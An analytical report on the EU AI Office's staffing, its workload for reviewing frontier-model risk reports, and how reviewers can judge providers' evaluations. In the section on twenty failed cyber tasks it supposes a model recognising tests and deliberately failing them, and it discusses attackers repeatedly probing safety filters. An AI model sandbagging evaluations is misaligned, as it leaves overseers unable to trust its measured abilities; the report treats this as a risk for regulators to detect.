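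The operations specialists may be more valuable than their title suggests. They will sort incoming messages, keep track of each provider and flag missed deadlines and inconsistencies. An evaluator who has to check whether an updated report arrived within five business days has less time to read it.

### Why hiring is slow

Applicants for the 2027 technology posts must be EU citizens. A Finnish researcher at an AI company in London would meet this requirement, but an equally good British or American colleague without EU citizenship would not. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another.

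Applicants register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. The Office keeps the forms and searches them whenever a vacancy arises. It may invite the best matches to computer-based multiple-choice tests, an interview, or both. Applicants must pass the tests before the Office can hire them, but neither the tests nor the interview guarantees an offer. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer in the AI Office, describes the remaining steps for contract staff, which include providing supporting documents and having a medical examination.

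Risto Uuk told the magazine Transformer that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Uuk heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards and gives money to Transformer's publisher. His account is still plausible, because an AI company that badly wants someone can make an offer much sooner.

If the researcher gets the job, her first contract lasts one year, and she spends nine months of it on probation. The Commission can renew the contract for up to six years in total. She would be giving up an industry job for one with much less security. Even if she stays for the full six years, the Office then loses someone who has learned how particular providers test their models and where their reports tend to be weak. However, contract posts let the Commission add specialists where it has too few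 permanent officials.

The Office pays well by ordinary standards. The magazine Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's 2025 job advertisements, and EU staff pay little tax on them. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to compete. The rules set starting pay by previous experience, so the Office cannot simply offer more for a rare skill.

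The effect of national balance on hiring is harder to judge. The European Commission particularly encourages applications from 14 member states with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Finland. But it reserves no posts for any nationality and promises to recruit on merit. Baneth does not believe there is a formal requirement, but suspects an unspoken political wish for a diverse staff. Transformer reports that pressure for national balance has slowed hiring and narrowed the choice of candidates. The formal citizenship rule probably matters more, since it excludes many qualified people before anyone reads their applications.

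Even among EU citizens, the office has few candidates to choose from. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, described the pool of European AI talent as "very small" and said that many of its members move to the United States for higher pay. Others prefer cities with a large AI industry, such as London or Paris, to Brussels.

The Office also has to keep the people it hires. At least two left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. That would be a serious loss if both came from the AI Safety unit, though it hardly matters for an office of 125. Bertuzzi reported another departure in December 2025 that was likely to lead to further changes in the Office's leadership.

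The 2026 recruitment came too late for the start of enforcement. Applications for the legal officer post closed on 17 August. Those for the 2027 jobs closed on 8 September, two weeks after the Office sent its first formal requests for information, so existing staff had to handle the replies. In late September, the New York Times still put the AI Safety unit at about 40 people.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

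The Office's closest counterpart in Europe is the AI Security Institute, part of the UK government's science and technology department. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, about two and a half times the total staff of the Office's AI Safety unit.

The Institute also has more money. According to its website, it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the British government promised it an additional £120 million in October 2026. The closest comparable figure for the AI Office is €46.5 million, which the Centre for Future Generations compared with the Institute's initial £100 million. Both of those figures are older, and the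 AI Office also has to fund work that the Institute doesn't do, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry.

The AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute differ most in hiring. The Institute can pay extra for scarce skills by adding a technical allowance to a normal civil service salary. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $87,000 to $195,000). At the top of that range, an allowance of £70,395 almost doubles the base salary of £74,605. The pay gap between London and Brussels is smaller after tax, and neither can match what the leading companies pay.

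It can also consider applicants of any nationality, but the same job requires a security clearance for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Someone applying from California might well struggle to get one. The selection process has at least as many stages as the Commission's, but it includes a take-home exercise based on the job and an interview about the result. These probably show more about a candidate's ability to do the work than a multiple-choice test.

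The government set up the Institute to work like a start-up, outside much of the usual bureaucracy, and it attracted senior people from the industry early on. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join it. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But the Institute's leadership also changed that year, from an interim director in mid-2026 to two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, by the end of November.

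The Institute is well staffed and funded, but it tests models and does not enforce a law. Developers have agreed to give it access before release, but it can't fine them or order them to withdraw a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The AI Office has these legal powers, but it also needs lawyers, case files and procedures that will survive a court challenge, and staff who do that work can't test models at the same time.

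The Institute's size is therefore a poor target for the AI Office, because a team that designs and runs its own tests needs more researchers than one that mainly checks other people's. The Institute does show that a government can recruit more than 100 technical specialists if it may pay them extra and hire foreigners. To copy the allowance or relax the citizenship rule, the Commission would have to change how it employs people, which the AI Office has no authority to do. The Office can already use many of the Institute's evaluation tools without hiring anyone, because the Institute publishes them.

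## How much review work there is and how many people it needs

Whether the AI Safety unit's 40 or so people are enough depends on how many Model Reports arrive and how closely the unit checks them. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it did not say how many reports it had received, so an estimate has to start with the companies and their models.

### How many providers and models

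The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The requests went to providers of all kinds of general-purpose models, and many of these providers probably have no systemic-risk model. Eight companies are obvious candidates for having one: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

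Chinese developers could add several more providers. In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which developers ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard, The Next Web reported. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all offer systemic-risk models in the EU, the list grows to 11. A range of eight to 12 providers therefore seems reasonable.

The number of models is less certain. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles figures from other sources, developers had trained over 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025, and announced about two a month in 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. If both are right, developers will add an average of 21 to 79 a year until then.

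The Office will probably receive fewer full Model Reports than that. Some of these models will never reach the EU market, and the Commission may treat others as versions of a single model. But new versions also create work, because each could require an updated report. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following July. If it released every version in between, it made six upgrades in less than a year.

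Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, concludes that regulators who rely on a training-compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The Commission is already reviewing the threshold. Raising it would leave the Office fewer reports to review without any hiring, but the Office would then have to find dangerous models below the new threshold by itself.

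The number of reports may also rise temporarily in 2027, because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If providers still offer ten of those older models by then, the Office would receive ten extra reports, mostly about models that newer ones have overtaken. It could reasonably spend less time on these reports than on the others.

### The calculation

The number of reviewers the Office needs is the number of documents multiplied by the days each takes to review, divided by the days a reviewer can spend on reviews in a year. The illustrative calculation below assumes 100 review days per person, a little under half a normal working year, because staff also attend meetings, follow up incidents, write guidance and train.

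In the lightest case, eight providers each send two full reports and two updates a year. A report takes 15 days to review and an update takes five, which adds up to 320 days of work and requires about three people. In the heaviest case, 12 providers each send five reports and five updates a year, and the Office spends 60 days on a report and 15 on an update. That adds up to 4,500 days and requires 45 people. The other two combinations fall in between.

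| Documents in a year | Light reading (15 days a report, 5 an update) | Close checking (60 days a report, 15 an update) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 providers, each with 2 reports and 2 updates | 320 days, 3 people | 1,200 days, 12 people |
| 12 providers, each with 5 reports and 5 updates | 1,200 days, 12 people | 4,500 days, 45 people |

Having 12 providers instead of eight multiplies the work by 1.5, and receiving five reports and updates from each provider instead of two multiplies it by 2.5. Checking them closely multiplies it by 3.75, as much as the other two changes combined. Of the three, the Office chooses only how closely it checks.

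A reviewer with 15 days might spend three comparing the report with the provider's Framework, two on each of the four main risks, two on safeguards and security, and two writing up the result. Two days on a risk is enough to notice a missing test or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the scores, but hardly enough to find out whether the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities.

A close check could include ten days on each risk, eight on safeguards and security, six on comparing the report with the Framework and earlier reports, and six on questions to the provider. In ten days, a reviewer can go through the tasks and the scoring, and request and read more sample answers.

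The Office could also repeat some of the tests. The Code of Practice suggests a minimum of 20 days for most evaluations. If one person repeated one evaluation for each of the four risks and spent 20 days on each, a report would take 140 days to review instead of 60. With 12 providers and the larger number of documents, the Office would then need 93 people.

AI tools could speed up some of this work, for instance by comparing a new report with the previous one line by line. Reviewers would still have to check what the tools found, and confidentiality would probably prevent the Office from uploading one provider's report to a competitor's chatbot.

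### A year of Haldens

Halden, the invented company described above, sent one full Model Report and three updates in a year. If 12 providers did the same and the Office checked everything closely, the reports would take 1,260 days of work and need about 13 people. Reviewing each company's Framework and its one serious incident, at ten days each, would add 240 days and need two or three more people.

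This estimate is probably too low, because Halden's updates were not all minor. One let the model control a web browser, and another covered a more capable version. Both deserve as much attention as a new model, whatever the provider calls them. If the Office spends 60 days on each of those two, the total for reports rises to 2,340 days, enough work for 23 people.

These are averages, and reports will not arrive evenly over the year. Forty people with 100 review days each a year can supply about 333 days a month. If ten reports arrive in the same month, checking them closely takes 600 days, so the office may not finish the last one for nearly two months, while customers use the models.

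Reviewers also can't all do every part of the work. If the Office receives 60 reports a year and spends ten days reviewing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in each, it needs six people who understand those subjects, before counting any updates. With only three, it can properly check those risks in half of the reports, however many cybersecurity experts it employs.

### The Office's other duties

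The AI Office has many jobs besides reading risk reports. The Digital Omnibus added AI systems to its work, including those built on a model from another company in the same group. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

The law excludes several kinds of system from the Office's supervision, including those used in law enforcement, border management and the courts, certain other high-risk systems, and AI in regulated products. The Office still supervises many of the most widely used chatbots. CADE notes that the Office can carry out on-site inspections, accept binding commitments and impose fines. Each of these takes lawyers as well as technical staff.

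The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the law, described the new work in more detail. The Office would supervise tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions and deal with systems that their providers had classified as not high-risk. From 2028 it would also run a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision.

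The proposal also gave the Office the task of assessing high-risk systems before release where the Act requires an outside assessment, though it could pass the work to approved private bodies. The Office has no such task for models. A company that can't sell its product until the Office has finished will press for an answer, while nobody presses in the same way for the review of a Model Report, because the model is already on sale. When staff are short, the assessments would tend to come before the reviews.

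Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, by which time the Office should have its new recruits. But the Office already enforces other rules for the systems it supervises. Since August 2026 it has enforced the bans on manipulative AI, on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and on unfair scoring of individuals. Since 2 December it has also enforced a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images.

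The Office also checks that chatbots tell users they are dealing with AI, that deepfakes are labelled, and that providers mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Politis reported that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the labelling rules. According to the European Commission, more than 180 organisations had signed the separate code of practice on AI-generated content by the time enforcement began. National authorities supervise many of the systems these rules cover, but the AI Office still has to look after this second code, which has far more signatories than the one for models.

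Complaints are the hardest part of the work to predict. Any person or company can use the Office's complaint tool to report a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. The Office also receives messages from whistleblowers and from businesses that build on a model. Suppose it receives 2,000 complaints a year, a small number for products with many millions of users, and each takes half a day. That would take 1,000 days of work a year, or ten people. Operations staff can do much of the sorting, but someone with technical knowledge has to recognise the few complaints that point to a dangerous model.

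The Office also writes a lot of guidance. In November 2025 the European Commission listed 12 sets of guidelines in preparation, on subjects from the classification of high-risk systems to the Act's overlap with data protection law. A year later the Commission was still consulting on one item from that list, a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In the same month the Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement, innovation, a proposed law on children and a cybersecurity plan. Two days later the Commission presented a survey of technological developments to the AI Board.

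Some of this work helps with reviews, since staff who survey new capabilities are better prepared to judge a report about them. Most of it, though, takes time from the same limited number of lawyers and technologists. The assumption of 100 review days a year may be too high for people who also have to write guidelines.

### The Commission's own estimate

The Commission estimated that supervising the additional AI systems under the Omnibus would take 53 full-time posts. That is more than the whole AI Safety unit has, which deals with the most dangerous models, and more than the 45 people in the heaviest of the four cases above.

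The 15 people it planned to move from existing work were:

- five officials;
- five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise;
- three contract staff to set up and run the sandbox;
- two people to manage IT tools for handling cases and registering systems.

The European Commission said it could move no more than 15 staff because its staff were already "fully allocated" to putting the AI Act into practice. Moving them would therefore leave other work undone, unless that work was about to end. Some of it may have been, since a code of practice needs fewer people once it has been drafted.

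The estimate is out of date because the final law adds some work and removes some. It covers systems from companies in the same group as the model's developer, but it also has a long list of exceptions. The Commission plans to track how many AI systems the Office supervises as a measure of the reform, so a better estimate should eventually be possible.

Supervising systems and models together could save time, as the Commission expects. One opportunity is ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the AI Office and the team enforcing that law connect their risk assessments. But the assessments under the two laws answer different questions, so one can't replace the other.

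### What outsiders think the Office needs

Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) called for more than 200 staff in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit by the end of 2025. At the time, the whole Office had about 85 people, with only about 30 of them working specifically on the Act.

He supported his case mainly with comparisons. Commissioner Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, and the UK's institute already had more than 150 without any law to enforce. He also pointed to signs of strain, such as companies having waited months for a template on training data. He argued that most of the extra staff should work on the most advanced models, because the Office needs experts on every systemic risk, as well as on markets and law, who can keep up with the technology.

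These are reasonable arguments for a larger team, but they don't justify the specific figure of 200. The platform team enforces a different law, and the British institute runs its own tests. Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026. Uuk, citing POLITICO, reported that Voss told a podcast enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

A group of AI experts proposed more specific numbers, with 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports these figures and also calls on the Commission to change its recruitment rules, on the grounds that the quality of staff matters as much as the number.

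Lawfare reported in May 2026 that Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, had recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain had also found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, according to Lawfare. Pour Demain's figure is for general-purpose models alone, whereas Voss's covers two units that also deal with the rest of the Act. Pour Demain's recommendation is therefore more demanding in scope, although it allows several more years.

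Five members of the European Parliament (Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Kristian Vigenin and Voss) wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the path of the Office's resources "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", as quoted by The Next Web. They did not say how many staff the Office needs. They come from several political groups, and Benifei leads the Parliament's work on AI. The letter matters politically because the new posts depend on the EU's budget, which the Parliament helps decide.

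A unit of 100 people has 10,000 review days a year. If it received 60 reports and 60 updates and spent 15 days on each update, it would have about 150 days for each report. That is far more than a close check on paper requires, but only slightly more than the 140 days needed to repeat one evaluation for each main risk. The experts' figure therefore makes sense if the Office regularly runs its own tests, but looks too high if it mostly reads what developers send.

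To reach Pour Demain's figure of 160 people, we must also assume that the number of models keeps growing. Suppose the Office received 79 new reports a year, the top of the range derived from the forecast, and one update for each. If it repeated tests at the same rate, it would need about 122 people for reviews. That would leave just under 40 for managers, lawyers and the supervision of ordinary general-purpose models. A total of 160 is plausible for 2030, but it depends on the highest number of models and the most thorough kind of review.

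Pour Demain has since given a reason for wanting that kind of review. In November 2026 it signed an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, along with The Future Society, CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the strictest duties in the Act rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a provider used and what its evaluations found. An Office that accepts a provider's results unless they look wrong needs far fewer people than one that tries to confirm them.

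### What the present staff could check

The Commission has answered doubts about its capacity by pointing to its technical staff and the posts it plans to add. It cited the technical staff in a reply to Parliament that Pisonero Hernández reported. In the Omnibus proposal, it judged its staff sufficient for the supervision it already had to do.

That judgement is defensible if the Office receives a moderate number of reports. Not everyone in the unit reviews evaluations, but if 25 people do, they have 2,500 review days a year between them. That is just enough time to check every document from 12 companies like Halden, including the two important upgrades at full length. Adding the Frameworks and incident reports would take them slightly over their limit.

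With 60 reports and 60 updates, the same 25 people could not check everything closely. Reading every document lightly would take 1,200 days, leaving them 1,300. Checking a report closely after a light reading takes another 45 days, so they could closely check 28 of the 60 reports. The 38 new posts would help only to the extent that the recruits work on models.

A regulator that closely checks fewer than half of the reports is doing respectably, provided it picks the right ones. The Office can prioritize the most capable models, those whose parameters anyone can download, and providers that have had serious incidents. It has to rely on a light first reading for the rest, and reviewers may well let through a polished report based on weak tests.

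## Judging a Model Report on paper

A desk review checks a Model Report without running the model. The reviewer compares the provider's conclusion with the evidence behind it, the provider's Framework and the Code of Practice. The AI Office has too few people to repeat many tests, so it will learn about a model mostly by reading.

Model Reports are confidential. The closest public evidence of what reviewers receive comes from companies' published frameworks and from system cards, in which developers describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. The confidential reports should be more detailed, because the Code requires information that companies have rarely published.

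### Completeness

Checking that the provider has sent everything is the easiest part of the review, and an operations specialist with a good checklist can do most of it. The material may be scattered, though, because signatories may refer to documents they have already sent instead of repeating them. They may also cover several models in one report if the risk assessment of one can't be understood without reference to another.

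A missing chapter is obvious, but only someone who knows how evaluations work will notice that a provider has given a score without the number of attempts or the tools used to get it. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a ready-made checklist of 28 criteria.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed system cards available, published in spring 2025 for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they scored, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, but no company met the other seven for any test. None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would prove the company's conclusions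 wrong.

The Code now requires something close to all three. A reviewer should probably read those parts of a Model Report first, because companies have had the least practice writing them.

### Risk scenarios

For each systemic risk, signatories must develop scenarios in which the model could cause the harm. Judging those scenarios takes an expert in the harm, such as someone who has investigated cyberattacks, and a colleague who knows how customers use the model. A scenario that would fit any model on the market is a bad sign.

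The scenarios also determine how hard the tests have to be, because the Code (Samwald et al.) requires testers to match the skill of the attackers in them. A provider that considers only an amateur working alone can follow this rule with fairly weak tests. The reviewer should therefore check which attackers are missing from the scenarios before looking at any scores.

Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, has a scenario in which its model explains hacking techniques to a criminal. The scenario was reasonable in April. After the July upgrade, the model can control a web browser, so it could carry out parts of an attack itself, and the scenario no longer covers the main danger. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable over time, which suits ordinary software better than agents that act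 on their own.

Published frameworks suggest that this part of the reports may lack detail. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said that companies other than Meta almost never described their scenarios publicly. This made it hard for outsiders to criticise a company's risk thresholds, because they could not tell what the thresholds were based on. He expected the Code to make scenarios routine.

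*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified, although the Code now requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

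These scores need some caution because they measure what companies had promised in public, not what they did, and some companies may have improved since. SaferAI produced the study and, according to Campos, also helped write one of the 12 frameworks, the one from the Emirati company G42.

### Elicitation

The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training for the task, so that a low score reflects the model's real ability. Testers must give the model tools at least as good as those customers are likely to connect to it. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

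The best reviewer for this step is someone who has built evaluations and seen them fail. They would be suspicious if the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task, used only standard prompts, or tested only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests. In the SaferAI study, seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on considering how later training and added tools could increase a model's abilities.

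The format of a test can hide an improvement. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version that asks for a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

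OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the system card came out. The card contained nothing false, but a reviewer who didn't know that scores on the easier format might have reached their ceiling would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

### Twenty failed cyber tasks

Suppose Halden reports that its model failed all 20 of its hardest cyber tasks, with one attempt at each, and concludes that the model cannot carry out a serious attack. How strongly does the result support that conclusion?

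Let p be the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind. If the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A model that succeeds 14% of the time would fail all 20 tasks in about one test out of 20. The 14% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But the test cannot rule out a rate that would matter to an attacker willing to try repeatedly. At 14%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 78% of the time.

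This calculation assumes that the testers measured the model's full ability. If an attacker with better tools would succeed twice as often as Halden's testers, the bound doubles to 28%. It doubles again, to 56%, if the model also recognises half of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them. Under the Code, such behaviour is deception, and testers must minimise the risk of it. If the model recognised every test, it could fail all 20 whatever its ability, and the result would set no bound.

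The trials may not be independent either. If all 20 tasks begin with the same difficult step, a model that cannot do that step fails all of them, and Halden has in effect run one trial instead of 20.

| What the reviewer assumes | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 independent trials that measure full ability | 14% |
| Better tools would double the success rate | 28% |
| The model also recognises half of the tasks and fails them on purpose | 56% |
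| The 20 tasks amount to five independent trials | 45% |
| The 20 tasks amount to one trial | 95% |

The doubling and the grouping are illustrations, and a real reviewer would rarely know the right figures. The reviewer can still reduce the uncertainty by asking for more evidence. With only 20 attempts, Halden can easily send the complete record of each instead of five random samples.

The reviewer should also ask how the model did on easier tasks it should be able to complete. If it failed those too, the test setup is probably broken. Results from the version with the fewest safeguards would show whether refusals explain the failures. The model's written reasoning may reveal that it suspected it was being tested, but a model could also recognise a test without saying so. Only new tests, which a later section discusses, could settle some of these doubts.

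More trials would also help if they used different tasks. Halden would need 299 independent failures to bring the upper bound below 1%. Running each of the 20 tasks 15 times gives 300 attempts, but these mostly show how the model performs on those 20 tasks.

### Results and risk tiers

Next, the reviewer compares the results with the risk tiers in the provider's Framework, which takes some statistics as well as close reading. Suppose Halden places a model in its higher tier when the model can complete at least 10% of such cyber tasks. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the model would have to fail 29 tasks in a row.

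A provider that gives a score without a measure of uncertainty has probably not done this calculation. Vague tiers are worse, because no result can clearly exceed them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" to define the risk they would tolerate, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on this point. The Code requires measurable tiers, so a signatory that relies on such words alone has not met that requirement.

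Scores also need a useful comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the test. Even so, the comparison with experts tells a reader much more than the comparison with earlier models.

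The reviewer should check when the provider last changed its tiers. Campos said Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude insider threats ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that its view of the risk had changed. Campos suspected the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet. The Code now requires signatories to log every change to the Framework and the reasons for it, so a reviewer can compare the dates with the release schedule.

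### Safeguards

In many reports, the provider will admit that the model has a dangerous ability but argue that safeguards stop users from using it. The Code requires more thorough testing of safeguards the more the report's conclusion depends on them, including tests by people trying to defeat them. The reviewer for this step should have experience breaking such safeguards.

A weak report might give the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a filter blocked. Real attackers change their approach when it fails. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The reviewer needs to know how long the testers spent looking for a way around the filter and what they found.

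The safeguards must also suit the way the provider releases the model. A filter on Halden's servers gives no protection if the company later publishes the model's parameters, because people can run their own copies without the filter.

Third parties rarely confirm that companies' safeguards work. In the SaferAI study, ten of the 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on having third parties repeat their safeguard tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a safeguard works just because several companies use it.

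### Outside evaluators

A respected evaluator's name lends a report credibility it may not deserve. The reviewer has to find out which version of the model the evaluators tested, what they could see and how long they had. Someone who has worked as an outside evaluator will know which restrictions matter. The findings are hard to interpret if the provider describes them without giving the dates or the limits on access.

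According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the Code's 20 business days. A few days may be enough for evaluators to run tests they already have, but probably not to design new ones, fix problems and run everything again.

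Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels:

- Black-box access lets evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, with very little information about how the company built it.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words, and substantial information.
- White-box access allows evaluators to examine the model's internals fully and train it further, with comprehensive information.

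Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level of access for minor updates, the second for models that are significantly more capable and the third for the largest advances. This is their interpretation of the Code, which does not specify what evaluators must receive. With more access, a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways of defeating safeguards. They think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms.

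Companies can give outside assessors more access and independence than they usually do. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. The report shows that Meta was willing to undergo outside assessment even though it did not sign the Code.

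Independence matters even when access is good. None of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study had committed to letting outsiders write up their findings without interference. The Code allows evaluators to send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office. A reviewer should prefer this route, because evaluators can then complain about a short deadline without going through the company.

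### The decision to release

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the decision to release the model follows from the rest of the report. This requires a senior person who can keep the whole argument in mind, since each part may look reasonable alone. For example, a provider might admit in one chapter that its elicitation was weak, then rely on the low scores in another. The safety margin should grow with such doubts. If it stays the same whatever the testers found, the provider probably reached its conclusion before weighing the evidence.

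METR's work shows that reviewers can detect an unsupported conclusion by reviewing documents. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR, which also had some non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though that does not mean the risk was high.

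METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR considered the quality of the reasoning separately. The AI Office should do the same, because clear writing can help reviewers notice a gap in an argument but can also make them more willing to excuse it.

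Anthropic chose to share these reports with METR, and a less cooperative company might write a report that is harder to check. Anthropic does not always seek outside review. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of its August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Evidence written by the provider

The main doubt about desk review is that the provider chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. Even a longer report may still come entirely from the provider. If the provider never ran a test that its model would have failed, the reviewer cannot find that failure in the results.

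Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, explain the incentive with an economic model. A company decides how easy its AI product is to audit and how much to do to reduce harm. It has to reach a minimum level of auditability to win customers. Going beyond that costs money and makes penalties more likely, so the company stops at the minimum. Its effort to reduce harm then depends on the expected penalty:

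effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through ordinary evidence + exposure through independent audits)

Ordinary evidence here comes from the company's own disclosures and its customers' monitoring. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing. The company reduces this to 37% when customers find it hard to switch to a competitor and nobody audits the product independently. It reduces the chance to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when there are also independent audits.

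The model's numbers are invented, and it describes a company selling to other businesses rather than reporting to a regulator. But the AI Office also relies on evidence that the provider largely controls. In the model, raising the minimum also reduces harm somewhat, because better documentation makes faults easier to prove. Model Reports can therefore be useful, but they don't replace independent checks.

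One of three replies to the doubt is that the Office can compare reports from different companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several companies' published frameworks with the Code's measures. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a draft of the Code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) arranges public test results by type of systemic risk. The Office can make fuller comparisons because it also has the confidential reports.

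Comparison is most useful where one company supplies something that another omits. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. The Office could ask each for what the others had supplied. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But comparison won't expose gaps that all the companies share, such as the seven STREAM criteria that no system card met.

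Another reply is that providers risk punishment for lying, since the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The threat of a fine probably deters invented results. It does much less to prevent poor tests that a company describes accurately, or promises too vague to enforce. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

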